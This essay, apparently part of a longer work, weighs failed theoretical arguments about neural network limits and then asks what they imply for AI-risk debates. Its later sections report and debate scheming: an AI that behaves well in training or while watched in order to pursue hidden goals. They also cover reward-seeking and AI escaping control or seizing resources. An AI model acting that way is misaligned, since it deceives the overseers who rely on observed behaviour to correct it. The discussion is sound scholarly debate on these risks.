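Logical formulas show how much easier a special case can be than the general problem. No known method quickly decides, for every formula, whether some choice of true and false satisfies it. But suppose each condition in the formula has at most two parts, such as "A or B". This condition means that if A is false, B must be true, and if B is false, A must be true. A computer can follow such implications quickly even in long formulas, and the formula is impossible to satisfy only if some statement and its opposite imply each other. Knowing that the general problem is hard is therefore not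 enough to tell whether a particular formula is hard.

Theorems about transformers correctly predicted some failures of trained models, so the blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Its reason is that the theory's results mainly describe fully general solutions as problem size grows without bound. These results are difficult to apply because it is hard to tell which real problems resemble the worst case.

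Finally, critics assumed the system would stay the same, but engineers changed it. LeCun's formula treats the error rate as a constant, but engineers reduced it and added ways to catch mistakes. Millière and Buckner state such limits more carefully, saying that transformers cannot solve some problems unless their design or the way they produce answers changes. This condition matters because publishing a limit gives engineers a reason to change whatever causes it.

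A later success counts against a critic only if it used a method that he said would not work. If he said that networks need a calculator, and engineers solved the problem by adding one, he was right.

### Sutton and Buckner on what the critics missed

Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) explains many of the failures by the falling cost of computation. Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers first built in what they knew about the subject. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a much larger scale. Sutton thought researchers made this mistake because they assumed the available computing power would stay the same. If computation per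 dollar doubles every two years, the same budget will buy 32 times as much after ten.

The essay accounts well for critics who judged networks by the small ones of their time, but less well for Fodor and Pylyshyn, who meant their argument to apply to networks of any size. It also leaves room for dispute about what counts as built-in knowledge. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the convolutional network that made the breakthrough on ImageNet in 2012 had a strong bias suited to images. Sutton treated convolution as one of the few general ideas that modern networks still needed, but someone else could call it human knowledge about images. The essay's four successes were also chosen in hindsight, and they cannot show that the general method will always win.

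Empiricism is the view that knowledge comes from experience, and Cameron Buckner's book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) says the critics attacked the wrong version of it. Historical empiricists such as John Locke, David Hume and William James denied that people have innate knowledge of particular subjects, but they thought the mind starts with general abilities, including perception, memory, imagination and attention. The critics instead pictured a blank slate that stores associations. Buckner argues that deep learning is empiricist in the historical sense, because designers give networks general-purpose structure and the networks learn the content from training.

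One of his examples is Locke's puzzle about abstraction. Every triangle we see has particular sides and angles, so how could anyone form a general idea of a triangle? In a convolutional network, some units detect a feature in particular places, and others respond if any unit in the first group does. After several rounds, a unit can respond to triangles of many shapes and positions without storing a picture of a general triangle.

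Buckner's account explains why so many critics inferred "no structure" from "no innate rules" and missed the possibilities in between. It is less useful for prediction, because when a network fails, an empiricist of this kind can always add another general ability instead of giving up the view. The comparison between abilities and parts of a network is also loose. A transformer's attention operation shares a name with human attention, but this does not show that the two work alike.

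### A proof that nobody can build human-like AI by learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning human-like AI from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a program that does the job is guaranteed to exist. Her program only has to do slightly better than chance. Suppose a description of a situation has 100 binary digits, and people would do 4 of 16 possible things in it. A program that picks at random behaves like a person 25% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat this by a margin that shrinks no faster than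 1 divided by some fixed power of the description's length. If the margin is 1 divided by the length squared, 25.01% is enough. She does not have to succeed every time she tries.

The proof compares her task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides binary strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and promises that either a small, fast program gets every label right or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable under standard but unproven assumptions in complexity theory.

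The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, with strings as the situations and labels as the behaviour.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats chance. If none exists, even the best program will score about 50%.
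5. The test score therefore reveals which case is true, so the method solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
6. Since that is impossible, Dr. Ingenia has no fast learning method.

The testing in step 3 is feasible. Distinguishing 50.01% from 50% takes roughly 100 million examples, but that number grows only as the fourth power of the length of the strings.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys", which look human in loose tests but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that more computing power and better methods will not help, because their theorem already allows for any method.

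### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy located the mistake in step 2. The paper uses the symbol 𝒟 for two different things. When it introduces the problem, 𝒟 is the source of examples of human behaviour, but in the proof, 𝒟 can be any source of examples that a computer could imitate in a reasonable time. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, and then its test score would be uninformative.

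A much simpler task shows the gap in the proof. Suppose we want to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A method that tries different brightness thresholds will learn this quickly. If we instead give it labels produced by a cryptographic function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random, it will score about 50%, but that score doesn't measure its ability to learn brightness. The proof doesn't depend on the examples being about people, so if we replace "human behaviour" with "brightness" throughout, the same steps "prove" that brightness is unlearnable too. Guerzhoy makes the same substitution with ImageNet, which networks have learned to classify.

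The proof does establish that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. The original paper's appendix requires a method that works for any source, and the proof can succeed for such a method, but Dr. Ingenia never needed one. Her perfect data and low standard made her task easier than a real engineer's, while having to learn from any source made it harder, so the result does not set a lower limit on how hard the real task is.

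Guerzhoy also considers two ways to repair the proof. The first is to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn from. Nobody has such a description, and what we know suggests that human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules. The second is to point out that people can carry out complicated procedures, including encryption, so their behaviour contains examples that look random. But people usually do this with pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the training data include the written steps. If the data leave out the steps and the secret key, no person could predict the result either, so it would be odd to require a human-like machine to do so.

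The proof also fits badly with what language models do. A reply picked at random from all possible strings of text would almost never make sense as an answer to an everyday question, but a chatbot gives a sensible answer most of the time. Millière and Buckner report that leading models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Defenders of the theorem could reply that it concerns what happens as situations become more complex without limit, but then it does not imply that learning fails in situations as complex as those people actually face.

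Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof. That year he also argued from evolution that if physical processes cannot produce human-level language in a reasonable time, then either a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is weaker than his first because it contains a version of the error he found in the proof. Complexity theory describes how difficulty grows across infinitely many problems, so one success on one finite problem would not refute the conjecture.

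Guerzhoy's main objection still stands, and it shows that the proof fails to support its headline claim. He acknowledges that the objection does not prove engineers will build human-level AI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that such AI is inevitable.

### Chomsky's proof about finite-state machines

A collection of famous mistakes makes theoretical arguments look worse than they are, because people retell the stories of claimed limits that failed. Limits that hold become textbook facts or routine design problems, and few people remember that they began as arguments about what machines could not do.

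Chomsky's argument against finite-state grammars held up. In the 1950s he considered a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and moves from one to another with each word. English lets speakers put one "if … then" sentence inside another, at least in principle without limit. Suppose a machine with 100 states reads 101 openings, where the first still needs one "then", the second needs two, and so on up to 101. At least two of the openings must leave the machine in the same state. From there it will accept the same endings for both, although they need different numbers of "then", so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

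The proof is still sound, and computer science students still learn it as a theorem about nested brackets. It helped to turn linguists towards grammars built from phrases. But it depends on unlimited nesting, so it can be misused in the same way as other results about unbounded length. Every real computer has a finite memory and therefore a finite number of states, as does a language model with a limited context. In practice, what matters is how many states a task needs. With two kinds of bracket, a machine must store which kind to close at each level, which takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states for ten levels and about a million for twenty. That is too many for a small table of states, but a computer with ordinary memory can do the task easily.

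A related argument of Chomsky's did much worse. He wrote that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, but that a statistical model would rate both as equally remote from English. Millière and Buckner say this contributed to a view, held for decades, that nobody could learn the rules of language from data alone. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested a small statistical model trained on newspaper text, and it rated the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. His model grouped words into classes, so it could estimate probabilities for word pairs that were absent from its training text. Chomsky's claim was true of models that only count exact sequences, but he applied it to statistical models in general.

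### Vanishing gradients

The other success was about training. In a recurrent network, backpropagation carries the error back through every word the network has read. At each step it multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends on the weights and on how strongly the units respond to small changes. If the factor is 0.9, a gradient that travels back 100 steps shrinks to about 1/38,000 of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing from the early words. If the factor is 1.1, the gradient grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable.

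Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 thesis. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published their own analysis in 1994. They showed that, in the recurrent networks they studied, the conditions that let a network store information reliably despite noise also make the gradient shrink, so badly chosen weights were not the only cause.

Engineers could see from the analysis what to change. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It has memory cells that carry a value from one step to the next with a factor of exactly 1, and other units that control when to write to a cell and when to read from it. Since 1 multiplied by itself 100 times is still 1, the gradient does not vanish. In their tests the network connected events more than 1,000 steps apart. Networks with many layers have a similar problem. A later remedy,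 which transformers also use, was to add each layer's input to its output, so that the gradient can also pass around the layer without shrinking.

Few people think of Bengio and his colleagues as failed critics, although networks now do what they found to be hard. They had claimed that learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent "is difficult" in recurrent networks, because gradients shrink as they are passed back through many time steps. The LSTM was designed to prevent this shrinkage, and its success at learning longer dependencies supported their explanation.

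### What the useful limits had in common

The useful limits described systems that people were using or proposing. The 1994 analysis covered the recurrent networks of its day, and Chomsky's proof covered a type of grammar that some of his contemporaries took seriously. The intractability proof is also precise, but it was not useful because it is about learning from any possible source, which nobody needs to do.

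They also identified a cause that someone could measure and change. An engineer who reads that a gradient shrinks by a tenth at each step can check this and try to bring the factor closer to 1. The claim that networks lack real variables is much harder to act on, because it is unclear what to measure or which change would count as adding real variables.

The better arguments distinguished what a network can compute from what it can learn. Bengio and his colleagues, for example, argued that suitable weights were hard to learn, not that they didn't exist. Many of the misleading arguments inferred one kind of limit from the other without a premise connecting the two.

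These comparisons rest on roughly a dozen well-known arguments, only a handful of which clearly succeeded. Everyone who classifies them already knows how they turned out, and it is easy to find an error in an argument once its conclusion has proved false. The cases also don't give a failure rate for theoretical limits, because they are not a random sample. To estimate one, someone would have to follow every claim of this kind from, say, one year's conference papers to its outcome, including the claims nobody remembers.

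## Who made the failed predictions, and what follows for arguments about AI risk?

Most of the failed predictions came from capability skeptics, who argued that neural networks would not gain certain abilities. Their failures are a reason to be wary of theoretical arguments about AI, including those of AI risk pessimists, who think advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. But the failures don't show that AI is safe, and they weaken the common argument that AI will stay too limited to do much harm.

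### From overfitting to AI risk

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope used the history of learning theory to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that optimists had not yet run into the real problems of alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. He expected those problems to turn the optimists into "grizzled old cynics" who understood why things were hard. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope replied that such cynics had often doubted deep learning. Learning theorists had expected large networks to memorise their training data, and by Pope's account they could easily explain why deep learning "couldn't possibly work" before it succeeded.

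Pope overstates how firmly theory ruled out deep learning, since theorists had loose guarantees and a widespread worry, but no proof that it would fail. His conclusion is still fairly modest. He argued that cynicism is a poor guide to which research will succeed and how hard it will be, and he estimated the chance of doom at about 5%.

A broader argument from the same history is that theory has repeatedly been wrong about neural networks, and that the case for advanced AI being dangerous deserves little trust because it rests largely on theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) express a similar distrust in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, though they don't rely on the history. They complain that a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers "vague theoretical arguments" and parables where readers would expect evidence. They have a stake in the question,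 because their critics say that their work will destroy the world.

The broader argument works only if theories about the dangers of AI fail for the same reasons as theories about what neural networks can't do. Otherwise, the skeptics' errors about capability give little reason to distrust other people's arguments about danger.

### The counting argument for scheming

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Pope argued that one argument for danger repeats the mistake in the old argument about overfitting. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training only because this serves a hidden goal of its own. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had set out a reason to expect scheming. An honest system needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any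 such goal gives it a reason to behave well. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than honest systems, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope built a parallel argument about overfitting. A network that generalises must get unseen cases right, whereas one that overfits can give any answers on them. Suppose the inputs are the eight possible strings of three binary digits and the answer is always 0 or 1. If training covers five of them, 2³ = 8 functions fit the training data, and only one is right on all three remaining inputs. With 30 unseen inputs, only about one function in a billion would be right on all of them. By this reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that overfits.

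Networks do not behave this way. Belrose and Pope describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those examples is useless on the other pairs, yet the network generalised to new sums.

Training could also find the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. They found weights that were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new cases, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new cases, although many of the bad solutions lay close to the one it found.

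Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all outcomes as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Each face of a die has a one in six chance if we count faces, but if we count every angle at which the die could come to rest, it should usually end up balanced on an edge or a corner, which almost never happens.

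The parallel is a good objection to anyone who simply counts possible goals. But although counting functions predicts overfitting, counting settings of the weights correctly predicts generalisation. In the experiments Wilson described, networks whose randomly picked weights fitted the training data generalised about as well as trained ones. Applying this to scheming would require knowing whether the weight settings that produce schemers are common or rare among all the settings that earn high reward, and nobody has measured this.

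Carlsmith replied along similar lines. He thought it had been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before the evidence came in, and he doubted that we can learn much about schemers from the absence of overfitting while we don't know what training favours. If we know only that Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants and one Indian restaurant, we should expect that he ate Chinese food. To change that estimate, we would need to learn something relevant, such as that he likes Indian food.

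Belrose and Pope also gave two reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. Deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching. Both arguments claim a priori limits on neural networks, and chain of thought weakens both. A model that writes out its reasoning can follow a long chain of steps, and Hahn and Rofin found that written steps remove the difficulty with highly sensitive functions. If the record of theoretical arguments is a reason to distrust them, it is also a reason to distrust these two.

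### What the claimants thought about AI risk

The people who made the best-known failed predictions mostly underestimated what neural networks would do. A pessimist about AI risk can therefore reply that their record doesn't count against her, because she expects AI systems to become very capable and worries about what they will do then.

The table gives the stated views of five prominent skeptics. Minsky's doubts outlasted the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. In *Logical vs. Analogical* (1990), he described purely numerical networks as "inherently deficient" at reasoning, though he thought purely symbolic systems had inherent deficiencies too.

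| Claimant | Claim about neural networks | Stated view of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky | Extending perceptrons to many layers would probably be "sterile", and purely numerical networks reason badly | Warned in the 1980s about programs that pursue goals we have not thought through and increase their own power |
| Jerry Fodor | Networks cannot explain systematic thought unless they implement a symbolic system | No well-known statement (he died in 2017) |
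| Noam Chomsky | Statistical models cannot capture what makes a sentence grammatical, and language models cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones | Feared in 2023 that machine learning would degrade science and ethics |
| Gary Marcus | Deep learning was nearing a wall and needed symbols | Warns of serious harm, and signed a 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful systems |
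| Yann LeCun | Errors build up in models that write word by word, so long answers go wrong | Dismisses fears of human extinction |

The table supports the pessimist's reply only in part. None of the claims in the middle column is about whether a capable AI system would be safe. But Minsky and Marcus doubted neural networks and also worried about AI, so capability skeptics and people who fear AI overlap. Minsky gave his warning in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*. A leading AI textbook also credits him with the example of a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving a mathematical conjecture.

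Marcus's two positions fit together well, because a system's unreliability can itself cause harm. For example, the system may invent facts that people believe or make mistakes in work that people have handed over to it. This danger shrinks if systems become dependable, but the danger Yudkowsky describes grows as they become more capable. Evidence against Marcus's view of deep learning can therefore support Yudkowsky's fears.

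The failed predictions also don't show that experts nearly always underestimate AI. A history of claimed limits includes only claims that something cannot be done, and any such claim that fails is an underestimate. Herbert Simon's 1957 forecasts and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists overestimated AI. Chomsky's 2023 claim about impossible languages was partly a complaint that networks learn too much.

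A good record of predictions about neural networks does not settle the question of AI risk either. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, which they had defended when few others did. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while LeCun dismisses that risk.

Fodor is also relevant to the debate on risk because of his attack, late in his career, on the theory of natural selection. He objected partly that selection cannot favour a frog that aims at flies over one that aims at little black dots if the dots around it are nearly always flies. Belrose and Pope see the same mistake in pessimists who fear that training will give an AI system a stand-in for the intended goal. In their view, neither frogs nor networks have precise inner goals, and evolution and training only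 have to produce the right behaviour in the situations that are likely to arise.

This answers Fodor better than it answers the pessimists. A frog moved to a room full of black beads will snap at them, whether or not it has a precise inner goal. Pessimists worry about this kind of change, where an AI system encounters situations that its training did not cover.

### Yudkowsky's record on neural networks

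Yudkowsky, the best-known AI risk pessimist, also underestimated neural networks. In a 2008 blog post on logical and connectionist AI, he mocked the idea that they were a revolutionary approach and pointed out that they had failed to produce real AI for 30 years, though he added that this fact alone supported no particular conclusion. He criticized traditional symbolic AI at least as harshly, and thought it would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon.

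The comment on connectedness posted under Minsky's name was a reply to this post. The commenter accused Yudkowsky of repeating misinformation about *Perceptrons* and said that backpropagation gets stuck on local peaks, which is the old worry about local minima. Yudkowsky answered that he was "no fan of neurons" himself.

Pope quotes another passage, in which Yudkowsky compared building a neural network because it resembles the brain to "science by voodoo doll". Pope takes this as a sign that Yudkowsky was one of the cynics who expected little from deep learning. Yudkowsky's defenders say he was attacking only the inference that a machine that resembles the brain in one respect will also be intelligent. Theirs is the more natural reading, and the inference is a bad one because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, an earthworm has neurons too.

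The writer Gwern Branwen has given the fullest defence of Yudkowsky. He says that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, and mainly objected that nobody could understand them well enough to make them safe. On this account Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, as was nearly everyone else, including Branwen. Branwen makes a partial exception for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected deep learning to reach human level in the mid-2020s.

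A 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky supports the defence. In it, he calls networks opaque and describes a "nightmare scenario" in which the field ends up with powerful, mature techniques that nobody can use to build a safe AI. He would have had no reason to fear this if he had been sure that networks would never become powerful.

Yudkowsky's later account supports his critics. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". He recalled telling people that adding more transformer layers would not lead all the way to artificial general intelligence, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. He had not claimed an a priori limit in the strict sense, since he offered no argument that networks could never succeed, but like the capability skeptics, he underestimated how far they would go.

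Pope reports another mistake that is more directly relevant to AI risk. In a discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky used generative adversarial networks, a method for training image generators, as an example of how rarely complicated ideas work on the first try. He assumed that they had not, but according to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked within a day. Yudkowsky's pessimism depends heavily on how hard it is to get new methods right the first time, so it matters whether he judges that difficulty accurately. But this is a single case, and a training method that fails at first does much less harm than an AI system that escapes control.

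In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions, such as his belief as a young man that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of other established researchers. He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples, and later conceded that the post had not done enough to support its main conclusion. An alignment researcher objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often made no bold claims.

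Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology and underestimated neural networks. These errors are a reason to discount his confidence, particularly when he is close to certain. They are a much weaker reason to reject a particular argument of his, because other people can check the argument.

### Claims about ability, goals and control

A dispute between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard shows how a claim about an AI's abilities differs from one about its goals. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then rewarding more intelligent machines for making people happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. They argued again by email in 2006, in a thread called *Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky held that the problem applied to learning from examples and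 rewards in general. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky's examples were primitive neural networks and systems that could not tell a human from a smiley.

Better networks have largely removed the danger that a machine cannot tell a person from a drawing. But a machine might distinguish the two perfectly well and still pursue whatever earned it reward, and better recognition would not prevent that.

Progress in ability does not refute this second worry, though the worry may be wrong for other reasons. Pope argues that rewards shape how a system thinks, and that realistic systems do not simply try to get as much reward as possible. He also doubts that Hibbard's plan would have worked, but argues that Yudkowsky's objection rests on beliefs about powerful minds that are hard to state exactly or test. To settle the matter, researchers would have to study which goals training produces, because the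 histories of perceptrons and overfitting cannot show this.

The history is relevant to how much anyone should rely on an untested chain of reasoning about neural networks. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% without a certain theoretical argument and at 40% if the argument is sound. If she thinks it has an even chance of being sound, her estimate is 25%. If the record of theory persuades her to halve that chance, her estimate falls to 17.5%. Even if she stops trusting the argument completely, her estimate falls only to 10%. The failures of capability skeptics do not show how large that starting figure should be.

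Arguments that neural networks cannot acquire some ability have a poor record, so they are also a weak basis for skipping precautions. This applies to Landgrebe and Smith's argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible, even though we would not need to worry about an AI's goals if it could never have the abilities that would make it dangerous. LeCun's confidence may be better founded, because he can believe both that language models are a dead end and that people will be able to control whatever replaces them, and only the first belief is about the limits of a kind of network.

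### Does beating past skeptics show that the next one is wrong?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, warned in 2022 against becoming overconfident because of past successes. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* describes researchers who were told for decades that neural networks could not do various tasks, and who proved the doubters wrong. When these researchers hear that nobody can accurately predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job, they tend to assume that the claim comes from another uninformed outsider who will turn out to be mistaken.

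Narayanan and Kapoor object that deep learning has faced different kinds of barriers. It overcame earlier technical barriers, such as shortages of data and computing power, as more of both became available. It now also faces what they call socio-technical barriers, which come from the way people and institutions work. They describe a team of data scientists working on car financing who struggled even to define what their system should predict. They also say that complex models have trouble beating simple statistical formulas at predicting social outcomes.

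One reason may be that the data do not contain the answer. Whether a new employee does well depends partly on later events, such as a change of manager or an illness. A larger network can find fainter patterns in a job application, but it cannot predict these events if the application contains no information about them.

Not all of their own examples have held up. They argued that Sutton's case for general methods fails outside narrow tasks with clear right answers, such as chess, Go and recognising objects, but language models have since become useful for much more open-ended work. They also called aligning a "supposedly imminent" artificial general intelligence fanciful, so they were not trying to help the pessimists. Their logical point still holds, because each barrier needs to be judged by what causes it.

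Pessimists about AI risk are also skeptics, because they doubt that engineers will be able to control very capable systems. Skeptics' failed predictions about what networks could do would count against this view if controlling a system were the same sort of problem as making it capable. The two problems may differ in one respect. Engineers improved networks by measuring their errors, and anyone can check the wrong sums of a network that cannot add. But a system that behaves well only while people are watching would produce no visible error for engineers to correct.

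Pope thinks the problems are more alike than this suggests. Training does not search for weaknesses in a safety method the way a hacker does in a program, so he expects a method that works 99% of the time to be close to a full solution. He accepts that a system that had already become hostile would search for them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training is likely to produce such a system before anyone notices.
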